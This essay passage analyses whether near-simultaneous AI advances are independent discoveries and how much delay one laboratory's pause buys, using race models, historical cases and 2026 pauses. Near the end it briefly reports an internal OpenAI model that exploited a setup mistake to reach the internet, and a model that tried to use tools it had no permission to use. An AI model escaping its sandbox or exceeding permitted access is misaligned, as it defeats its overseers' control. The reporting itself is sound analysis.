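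Critics of restraint also expect the work to move to wherever the rules are loosest. Matthew Barnett has raised this worry about a long ban on AI. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* denies that this has happened with other technologies. That seems too strong, at least for the organisation's own examples of fracking and genetically modified organisms, since some countries restrained them while others carried on.

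A greater difficulty with "only delays" is that no evidence could count against it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody breaks a given restraint. After fifty years, about 61 per cent of such restraints will still hold. If the chance is 5 per cent a year, about 8 per cent will. Both figures eventually approach zero, so a defender who sets no deadline can never be wrong. But the two cases are very different for anyone alive during those fifty years, and people's decisions may affect which one we are in.

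The yearly chance may also change over time. It might rise if the technology gets cheaper and easier until a student could manage it. It might also fall. Korzekwa points out that people usually learn to make a thing more cheaply by making more of it, so a technology that nobody deploys may stay expensive. The cost of building nuclear plants fell as more were built, until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition slowed construction, and costs began to rise, which made the plants harder to justify. Geoengineering has a similar problem, since opponents cite the lack of evidence that it is safe, and that evidence is lacking partly because people oppose the experiments.

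Some restraints also do little good unless they are complete. With most past technologies, the risk grew with the amount built. Two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one, so even partial restraint helped. Korzekwa thinks AI may differ, because a single powerful system might endanger everyone.

A record that could settle the matter would cover technologies that were feasible by a known date and that some identifiable firm or government could have profited from. They would be chosen before anyone knew how they turned out, and would include some that nobody tried to restrain, for comparison. For each technology, the record would list who tried to stop it, how many of the capable parties joined them, and how many years passed before its first use and before its routine use. If the restrained technologies came into routine use about as soon as the others, the claim that nobody decides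 would look right. The claim would look wrong if they came into routine use decades later, or if the yearly chance of use fell the longer a restraint held. Human gene editing would belong in the record, starting in about 2015. The steam engine that Hero of Alexandria described in antiquity would not, because nobody then could have cast the cylinders it needed to drive a mill.

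## Are near-simultaneous advances at rival AI laboratories multiple discoveries?

Most near-simultaneous advances at rival AI laboratories are not multiple discoveries, at least in Merton's sense. The laboratories often reach the same milestone within weeks of each other, but in the cases with the clearest dates, the later laboratory either knew that the first had succeeded or was scaling up a method that both already had.

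Near-simultaneous advances at rival laboratories can arise in three ways. In independent origin, each laboratory works out something new on its own. In fast following, one laboratory shows that something works and a rival then makes its own version. In parallel scaling, both laboratories already have the method, and each adds computing power, data or engineering until a score passes some threshold. Only independent origin produces a multiple discovery. Parallel scaling is more like Kroeber's example of the two expeditions to the South Pole.

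The gap between two announcements is a poor way to tell these apart, because companies choose when to announce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, lists OpenAI's model o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. It also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex as both released on 5 February 2026. Like Bell and Gray's coincidence, the shared date is striking, but it is weak evidence of when either company could first have built its model. It is more useful to ask what each laboratory could have known during the work.

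### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced one, o1-preview, on 12 September. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Rivals could learn a good deal from the announcement. Its charts showed that o1's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics exam for school students, rose steadily with more training and with more time spent on each answer. It also included the model's chain of thought on several hard problems. OpenAI withheld the algorithm and the training data, and it hid the raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

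| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1-preview |
| November 2024 | Moonshot, another Chinese company, releases a mathematics model, k0-math |
| December 2024 | Moonshot releases k1, which reasons about images |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, and Moonshot releases Kimi k1.5 |

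*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, describes how GRPO works. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and a program checks each one against the known solution. Suppose four are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0, ignoring a second reward for putting the answer in the required format. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones and less likely to produce answers like the wrong ones. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it human examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. OpenAI had reported 74.4 per cent for o1.

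The main discovery behind R1 was that large-scale reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason at length. OpenAI announced this on 12 September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 is a case of fast following by an unusually well-placed team. DeepSeek did not get the GRPO algorithm from that announcement, since it had published the algorithm seven months earlier. Given its earlier work on mathematics, DeepSeek might have made the main discovery anyway, but showing that it was about to would require dated records of its experiments from before OpenAI's announcement.

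Moonshot's models are also examples of fast following. Longport, a financial site, noted that k1.5 was the company's third upgrade of its reasoning models in three months. The first came only about two months after o1-preview, so Moonshot had probably started some of the work before o1-preview's release.

R1 and Kimi k1.5 are a better candidate for a multiple discovery than either one paired with o1. A technical blog post, *deepseek R1 Kimi k1.5* (2025), summarised both on 20 January. Both companies had found that a fairly simple recipe was enough, without the separate model that many researchers had expected to need for grading each step of the reasoning. Neither company could have copied the recipe from the other's release, so R1 and Kimi k1.5 are a doublet unless the recipe passed between the companies earlier, through staff or conversation.

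However, both companies had read the same announcement, much as Mayer and Helmholtz may both have got their start from Liebig. Their near-simultaneous results are evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot could have replaced each other, but not that either could have replaced OpenAI.

### Gold medals two days apart

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google DeepMind announced the same result on 21 July. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language and solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42.

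No laboratory could build such a system in two days, so neither result came from the other. But the close dates are little evidence that the two systems were ready at the same time, because the olympiad happens once a year and everyone who wants to try the new problems does so in the same week. If OpenAI's system had been ready in March and Google DeepMind's in July, the announcements could have come out on the same days. The dates do show that both laboratories had reached this level by July 2025. A year earlier Google DeepMind had announced a silver-medal result, using systems that worked partly in a formal language for proofs, so the gap between the two laboratories could have been many months.

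The goal was also public. Every rival knew from Google DeepMind's silver medal how close gold was, and reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning had been common knowledge since January. This was most likely parallel scaling, in which two laboratories pushed a shared general method toward the same goal. Each may have found something new along the way, but neither published enough about its system for outsiders to tell whether it did, or whether both found the same thing.

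### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. One test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish the attack, finishing it in three of ten attempts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and by May it had also finished in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By then a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing in six of ten.

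Sixteen days is far too short for OpenAI to have trained GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement, which rules out fast following from this result. But that does not make the two models a multiple, because it is hard to say what either laboratory had discovered. AISI designed the attack and used it to test general-purpose models. Models had also been improving gradually before any finished it. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and Mythos Preview averaged 22. If several laboratories' models are all improving quickly, their latest versions will tend to pass any fixed mark at around the same time. The mark here was step 32, but it could as easily have been step 20, and a different pair of models might then have passed it together.

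This is the clearest case of parallel scaling, but the size of the jump is harder to explain. AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that trend. The two rivals may have benefited from something they shared, such as better chips or an idea that had spread between them. Or AISI, which based its estimate on only a few models, may have underestimated the rate of progress. AISI could not say whether the jump was a one-off.

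### How results travel between laboratories

The independence of two AI laboratories is doubtful from the start, because so much passes between them.

Rival laboratories learn from each other most obviously through publications. DeepSeek designed GRPO as a simpler form of PPO that needs less computation, and researchers at OpenAI had published PPO in 2017. OpenAI's use of chains of thought followed a 2022 paper from Google. OpenAI and Google later published much less about their best models, but the older papers were already public.

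Researchers who move between laboratories bring knowledge that published papers leave out. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals for a new laboratory. That laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 155 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, matching Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. Meta also had ample money and computing power, so the recruits may not deserve all the credit. But Kang and Bekkers found that merely attending the same meeting made similar patents several times as likely among mobile phone engineers, and hiring a rival's researcher involves much closer contact.

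A laboratory can also learn from a rival's product by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A distilled model is not an independent discovery. In November 2024, two months after o1-preview appeared, Huang, Zou and colleagues described in *O1 Replication Journey* a model they had trained on answers from o1, obtained through OpenAI's paid service. It surpassed o1-preview in mathematics. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models too. If the accusation was right, DeepSeek took more than an idea from OpenAI when it built R1, though the hidden chains of thought would have limited what it could take.

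The least a rival can learn is that something works. Hancock knew this much once he had handled Goodyear's rubber, and everyone knew it about reasoning models after September 2024. Such knowledge matters in mathematics too. In 2026 OpenAI reported that its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had solved ten open problems. One was to prove the existence of nonsofic groups, which are infinite groups that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain way. According to a post quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable then proved this too, in their ordinary chat interfaces. The newsletter argues that often the only barrier had been asking the right question. Someone who knows that a problem has just been solved is more likely to ask that question and to let the model keep trying.

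Shared chips and benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), by contrast, don't carry a result from one laboratory to another. Many laboratories buy their chips from Nvidia, so a new generation reaches them at about the same time, although Google designs its own. Laboratories also test their models on the same benchmarks, as OpenAI and DeepSeek both did with the AIME. Sometimes one laboratory supplies the test for another. Most of the problem statements in a recent benchmark that Astra attempted came from a library that Google DeepMind maintains.

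These are the shared conditions that Merton thought made discoveries inevitable, and two laboratories can share them and still work independently. They help explain why advances come close together and take similar forms. They also mean that what the laboratories build is not a random sample of what could have been built, so ten companies with the same chips, papers and tests amount to fewer than ten separate tries.

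### A lead of seven weeks

Single cases could be unrepresentative, so it helps to look at how long each leading model stays in front. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. From February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it, to mid-2026, the lead changed hands 17 times. Half of the leading models stayed in front for about seven weeks or less.

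The 17 changes are between models, and sometimes both models are from the same company. Globaia, which publishes a dashboard of Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories, over a period that starts with GPT-4 and ends later than the period covered by the 17. If both counts rest on comparable versions of the index, at least five of the 17 changes were between models from the same company. Twelve changes in the roughly two and a half years after GPT-4 lost its lead would mean that a laboratory typically stayed ahead for two or three months.

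Some changes in the ranking of AI models may not reflect real differences between them. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released four models that Epoch AI scores between 155.3 and 156.6. The uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide, so nobody can say with confidence which model was best. A ranking that depends on such small differences will often change by chance.

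Parallel scaling would produce frequent changes of leader. If three laboratories improve at about the same speed and release models at different times, the newest model will usually lead, whether or not anyone has discovered anything. The two longest leads belonged to GPT-4, which The Decoder calls a genuine outlier, and o1, the first reasoning model, which led for just over three months. This suggests that rivals took longer to match new methods than larger versions of old ones, though the evidence comes from only two models. If several laboratories had been about to release a reasoning model in September 2024, o1's lead would have been shorter.

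Companies that let anyone download their models follow at some distance. There are several estimates of how far behind these "open-weight" models are, and of how far Chinese models trail American ones:

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, Epoch's index, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| The same, in an earlier estimate | 3 months on average |
| The open-weight GLM-5.2 behind GPT-5.4, another index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
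| Open-weight models behind closed ones, at judging furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, Epoch's index, from 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Epoch AI's four-month figure, from May 2026, relates most directly to the frontier. The estimate for GLM-5.2 comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which measures only how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. At the time, the best closed model scored far above both.

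The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private ones. Developers can prepare models for a public test, by accident or on purpose, in ways that may not help much with anything else. Adjusting Epoch's four-month figure by the same factor would give a lag of seven or eight months.

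The lag has probably shortened since GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3, to match GPT-4, whereas R1 appeared four months after o1-preview. But R1 was only the first really capable open reasoning model and had not fully caught up with the closed ones.

A lag of a few months doesn't show that the followers would have made the advance anyway, because they have the leader's papers, products and example throughout. It measures how fast they can follow. Reversals in the order would be better evidence that they could have made the advance themselves. The leading American laboratories often overtake one another, but Chinese laboratories had not overtaken American ones by the time of Epoch AI's comparison, since every model at the frontier from 2023 on had been American. Chinese laboratories may have been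 behind because they were copying or because they had fewer advanced chips, and a constant lag is consistent with either explanation.

### Equal scores from different machines

De Laval and Parsons both built steam turbines, but only Parsons's suited a power station. AI models with similar benchmark scores can differ just as much in what they are suited for.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had nearly equal scores on Epoch AI's overall index, 166 and 164, but the companies had built models with different strengths. Epoch's *AI in math* also gives separate scores by subject. Astra led in mathematics, with a record 170, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

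Similar scores can also hide different methods. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 147.4 on the index, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from December of that year, scored 146.5. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 120 times as much computation to train its model. Epoch marks the Grok figure as speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, xAI still used about 12 times as much computation to get almost the same score. Building a model with an enormous amount of computation and building an equally good one with much less are separate achievements, and the second may depend on having seen the first.

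Progress on a single test has the same weakness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. Later in 2026, Fable 5 solved 88 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI within months, but the scores would look the same whether it had used OpenAI's techniques, found its own, or simply trained harder on mathematics.

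The reasoning models R1-Zero and o1 scored within four points of each other on the AIME. DeepSeek published its method and OpenAI did not, so outsiders can't say whether they made the same invention. They can say that both companies built a model that reasons at length after reinforcement learning. That broad description supports the claim that someone else would have made a reasoning model, but it doesn't support claims about any particular model's abilities, price or safety.

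### Problems with a fixed wording

Open mathematical problems avoid part of this difficulty, because their wording is fixed in advance, as it was for Egorychev and Falikman.

One such problem, from a collection of open problems that Epoch maintains, comes close to a real multiple. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve it. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, when Epoch then gave the problem to other models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could also solve it at least some of the time. Both models came out before GPT-5.4 Pro, so their training could not have included its solution. If they also could not look it up during the test, they found their answers independently.

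So at least two rival models could have solved the problem before the first solver was released. For a few weeks the discovery was possible, but nobody had put the question to the right model and persisted. This is unusually good evidence that the discoverer was replaceable, because Epoch could rerun the discovery with a different one, which historians cannot do. But it is also evidence that the person who decides to ask is important.

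Harder problems gave the opposite result. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the questions posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

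Luck could easily produce a score of two to nothing, but it is unlikely to explain Astra's results, because Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and the other in all four. The other four models tried each problem only once. A model with a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem would fail both a quarter of the time, so one model's failure on both is weak evidence about its ability. If all four models had that chance and the attempts were independent, they would all fail both problems about 0.4 per cent of the time.

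The result is still weaker evidence against convergence than it first appears. Two of the four losing models were OpenAI's own and the other two were Anthropic's, so the test compared Astra with only one rival laboratory and included no Google model. Epoch also made extra attempts with Astra alone, which brought Astra's total to five problems. Astra's attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, and nobody knows how Fable 5.1 would have done with the same money. A model might also find a proof but fail to write it in Lean in time. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem, its proof ran to 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

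Even so, one laboratory's model could reliably produce these two results, while its rival's best model did not produce them on the same terms. For a while, at least, none of the other models tested could replace Astra.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems on the list had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. These would become multiple discoveries only if another laboratory's model solved the same problems without having seen the answers. Epoch can still check this with the models it has tested so far, because the latest published training cutoff among them is June 2026, before anyone had solved a problem on the list. It will be harder with later models, whose training data may include OpenAI's proofs.

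## How much delay does one laboratory's restraint buy?

Suppose five equally capable laboratories are independently trying to build the same AI system. Each one's chance of success stays the same from month to month, and a laboratory working alone would take 20 months on average. Together, the five succeed at five times the rate of one, so the first success comes after 4 months on average. If one laboratory abstains, the other four take 5 months on average, so its restraint delays the first success by one month.

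That month is the average of a four-in-five chance of no delay and a one-in-five chance of a delay averaging 5 months. Abstaining makes no difference to the date if another laboratory would have been first anyway. If the abstainer would have been first, the wait for one of the other four adds 5 months on average.

The delay depends most on how the rivals respond. Suppose they have been learning from the abstainer and work at half their former rate without its help. If the abstainer drops out just before it would have succeeded, and tells nobody what it knows, the expected delay is 10 months instead of 5. But rivals may also speed up, much as outsiders moved into the subfields of eminent biologists who had died. If the four rivals hire the abstainer's staff, buy the chips it no longer wants and each become 25 per cent faster, they succeed at the same rate as all five laboratories did, so the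 restraint causes no delay.

The assumption of a constant monthly chance is also doubtful. It suits a search for an idea that might come at any time, and it implies that a laboratory with a year of work behind it is no closer than one that started yesterday. Laboratories scaling up a shared method are more like runners moving at a steady speed. If the leader drops out, the delay equals its lead over the next runner, and if any other runner drops out, there is no delay. Leading AI laboratories have typically held a lead of two or three months, so in a steady race, one of them could delay the result by about that much at most.

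These figures are for a laboratory that stops for good. If one of the five only pauses for d months at the start and then rejoins, the first success comes on average after

5 − e^(−0.2d) months.

If one laboratory pauses, the expected time to the first discovery rises from 4 months with no pause towards 5 months with a very long one. A six-week pause, or about 1.4 months, raises it to 4.24 months, a delay of about a week. If all five laboratories paused for six weeks, the delay would be the full six weeks.

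The difference is even larger when laboratories stop for good:

| Laboratories that abstain | Average time to first success | Delay added by the latest to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | none |
| 1 | 5 months | 1 month |
| 2 | 6.7 months | 1.7 months |
| 3 | 10 months | 3.3 months |
| 4 | 20 months | 10 months |
| 5 | never | unlimited |

Each additional laboratory that abstains adds more delay than the one before, because fewer rivals remain. This follows from the same arithmetic that made each of the ten rival teams look unimportant.

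### Not building, not publishing, not releasing

The calculation assumes that a laboratory holds back by not building the system. The laboratory could also build it in secret, in which case the system exists just as early but rivals can't learn from it. Or it could announce the result and withhold only the product, in which case rivals can start copying at once and only the public has to wait.

A laboratory can also keep using an AI model that it withholds from the public. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this estimate was for an internal model, not the one Anthropic had just released. So holding back a release may not delay a laboratory's next model.

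### The neutrons of 1939

In 1939 physicists tried withholding uranium research, as the historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). That January, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported from Berlin that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Physicists in several countries immediately asked whether each split released more neutrons, which could split more atoms in a chain reaction that might power a bomb. On 2 February Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that they not publish results on this question.

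In March Szilard and Walter Zinn found the extra neutrons at Columbia University, as did Enrico Fermi's team. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to hold them. But Joliot's team had also found the neutrons, and published in *Nature* on 18 March. When the Americans pressed for an agreement, the French replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. The Columbia papers came out in April. The two teams had withheld their results for about a month without delaying anyone else.

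On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission released 3.5 neutrons, which made a chain reaction look likely. In the last ten days of that month, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German authorities about uranium, and officials held a first meeting on the subject in Berlin. If the French had kept quiet, those letters might have come later, but probably not much later, since fission was a German discovery and three teams elsewhere had found the neutrons within weeks of each other.

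Secrecy worked better when most of the relevant laboratories joined in. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, and authors agreed to leave sensitive ones unpublished. At Szilard's urging, Fermi withheld his finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it a convenient material for a reactor. Withholding it may have mattered a good deal. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured less pure graphite and got a discouraging figure, and the German project came to rely on scarce heavy water from Norway. If Bothe had seen the American figure, he might have found his mistake.

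In *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), the historian Mark Walker gives reasons to doubt that this was decisive. Other German scientists suspected that impurities were to blame, and army officials thought that pure enough graphite would cost too much. Walker gives more weight to the army's judgement in early 1942 that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war. The secrecy may therefore have delayed the German project by years or hardly at all.

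Withholding fission papers seems to have backfired in the Soviet Union. Early in 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped carrying them. He concluded that the missing physicists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) also describes the intelligence that Moscow was getting from Britain, so the Soviet programme can't be attributed to Flerov's letter alone. Still, a whole field can't easily hide that it has stopped publishing, and Flerov could infer from the silence that others thought a bomb was worth attempting.

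Szilard's first attempt at secrecy was close to one laboratory abstaining from a race among equals, and the delay it produced was what the calculation would suggest. The later secrecy covered many laboratories and kept at least one useful number from a rival that had got it wrong. But this happened during a war, and the people keeping the secret were building the bomb themselves.

### GPT-2 and its copy

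In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published a paper on the model but released only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

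Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already released their own model of the same size in August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The public therefore had a very similar model after six months, instead of waiting nine for OpenAI to release its full version.

These six months, like the lag between closed and open models, measure how fast someone could follow OpenAI's published method, not how long a model like GPT-2 would have taken to appear without OpenAI.

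### Holding back in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's rules for developing more powerful models. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause if its safeguards were not good enough. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, no longer commits the company to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Requiring a lead makes some sense in a steady race, because a leader's pause delays the frontier by at most the size of its lead. But rival laboratories are usually so close together that a company with such a rule may seldom have to pause.

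Also in February, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that the company let only a small group of cyber defence partners use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks and released them generally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing this.

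The public got a comparable model before June, though. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and it later completed AISI's simulated network attack as often as Mythos Preview had at first. By that one test, Anthropic's restraint kept this level of skill out of general use for about two months rather than four. In October, about eight months after it first had Mythos, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

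*OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks in August because of security risks it had found in Astra, its next model. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation again after an internal model exploited a mistake in its setup and reached the internet. *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* (UA.News) reports that work resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked during training. It dates the incident to 2 September, while other reports date it to 20 September, so the second pause lasted about four weeks at most and perhaps less than two.

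*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI also called off a release after the model failed tests of safety and honesty. The model sometimes tried to use tools it had no permission to use. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) notes that OpenAI may train later models from the same base, so it keeps most of what it learned from building this version even though users don't get it.

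Anthropic then put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, according to its filing for a stock market listing. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities, and the weights are the numbers that make up the finished model.) In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. He also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

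### What did the rivals do?

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the whole frontier seemed to have slowed during OpenAI's August pause, although there was no formal agreement. The apparent slowdown didn't last. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, while OpenAI was dealing with its models' unauthorised internet access. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost from a site hostile to the proposed slowdown, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had been due to begin pretraining their successor.

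These releases show that rivals did not stop, but they should not be read as responses to the pauses. A model released in October has been in preparation for months, and its maker would probably have released it at about the same time whatever OpenAI did in September. Finding out whether rivals sped up would require their internal training schedules from before and after each pause. To learn whether they slowed down because they had less to copy, one would have to wait for the models they began training in the meantime.

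### From six weeks to two or three days

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has estimated how long Anthropic's measures would delay several milestones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities from the six-week pretraining delay at only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. That median is less than the one-week delay that a six-week pause produces in the race of five.

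The main reason is that Anthropic stopped one activity, not the whole laboratory. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research has continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. If researchers use the six weeks to find a better way to train the model, the run that starts in January may produce more than the one planned for November would have.

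Lifland expects the 14-day waiting period to cause more delay than a postponed training run, because it applies again to each new model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five, generously assuming that the requirement starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these figures are medians of very wide distributions.

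### Is a short delay worth having?

The most obvious argument that such restraint is futile is that others soon make the same advance, and the cautious company loses ground by waiting. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. OpenAI has said that its September pause hurt it competitively.

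A laboratory that believes it is safer than its rivals has a further argument against stopping alone. Roger Dearnaley makes it in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the chance of things going right is about 80 per cent if Anthropic gets there quickly and 60 per cent if anyone else does. In the race of five equal laboratories, the overall chance would then be 64 per cent if Anthropic took part and 60 per cent if it abstained. Abstaining would be worth it only if one extra month raised the others' chances by more than 4 percentage points.

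That seems a lot to expect from a month's delay. But people in every laboratory can make this calculation with their own laboratory as the safe one, and if they all do, none of them stops. The calculation also treats the rivals' speed as fixed. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety induces others to race towards superintelligence too. If they are right, a leader that steps back also removes part of what drives the others, and so delays the field by more than the one month expected if rivals were unaffected by its decision.

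A short delay can also be useful if someone has work to do during it. The partners who had Mythos before its general release could look for flaws in their own software while few attackers had anything as good, and two months is a long time for that work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Better security could also affect the race, because a rival that steals a finished model doesn't have to wait at all. Six weeks spent preventing theft might therefore delay that rival by much more than six weeks.

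Making very capable systems safe is a harder problem, and the people asking for time to solve it want far more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that opened his campaign in September, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. If one of five equal laboratories abstained, it would delay the result by a year only if each laboratory needed an average of 20 years to succeed alone, and nobody in this debate expects them to take that long.

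Even a joint American pause might not be enough. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American laboratory stopped, Chinese laboratories advancing at a steady pace would reach the same point within about that time, or later if they have been relying on American papers and models. That delay barely reaches the bottom of Amodei's range. Lifland therefore thinks that an international agreement is probably necessary, and he wants American companies to pause research now, partly to show China that they are serious.

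On this view, the point of stopping first is to get others to stop. If one laboratory's decision to stop had a 10 per cent chance of persuading three of its four rivals to stop, the expected delay in the race of five would rise from 1 month to 2.5, and most of that delay would come from the cases in which the rivals stopped. Amodei says he has seen companies influence one another by example in a more modest way. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

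The events of 2026 show some signs of this. Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and left any limit on the pace of AI to agreement among companies and governments. A White House accord later that month advocated similar steps across the industry. On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But this was a proposal, and OpenAI did not announce a matching delay.

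Companies that want a slowdown may also be unable to agree on one. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that a pact among competitors to slow development could count as illegal collusion, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. A law binding every company would avoid this problem, which is one reason Amodei wants the waiting period in legislation.

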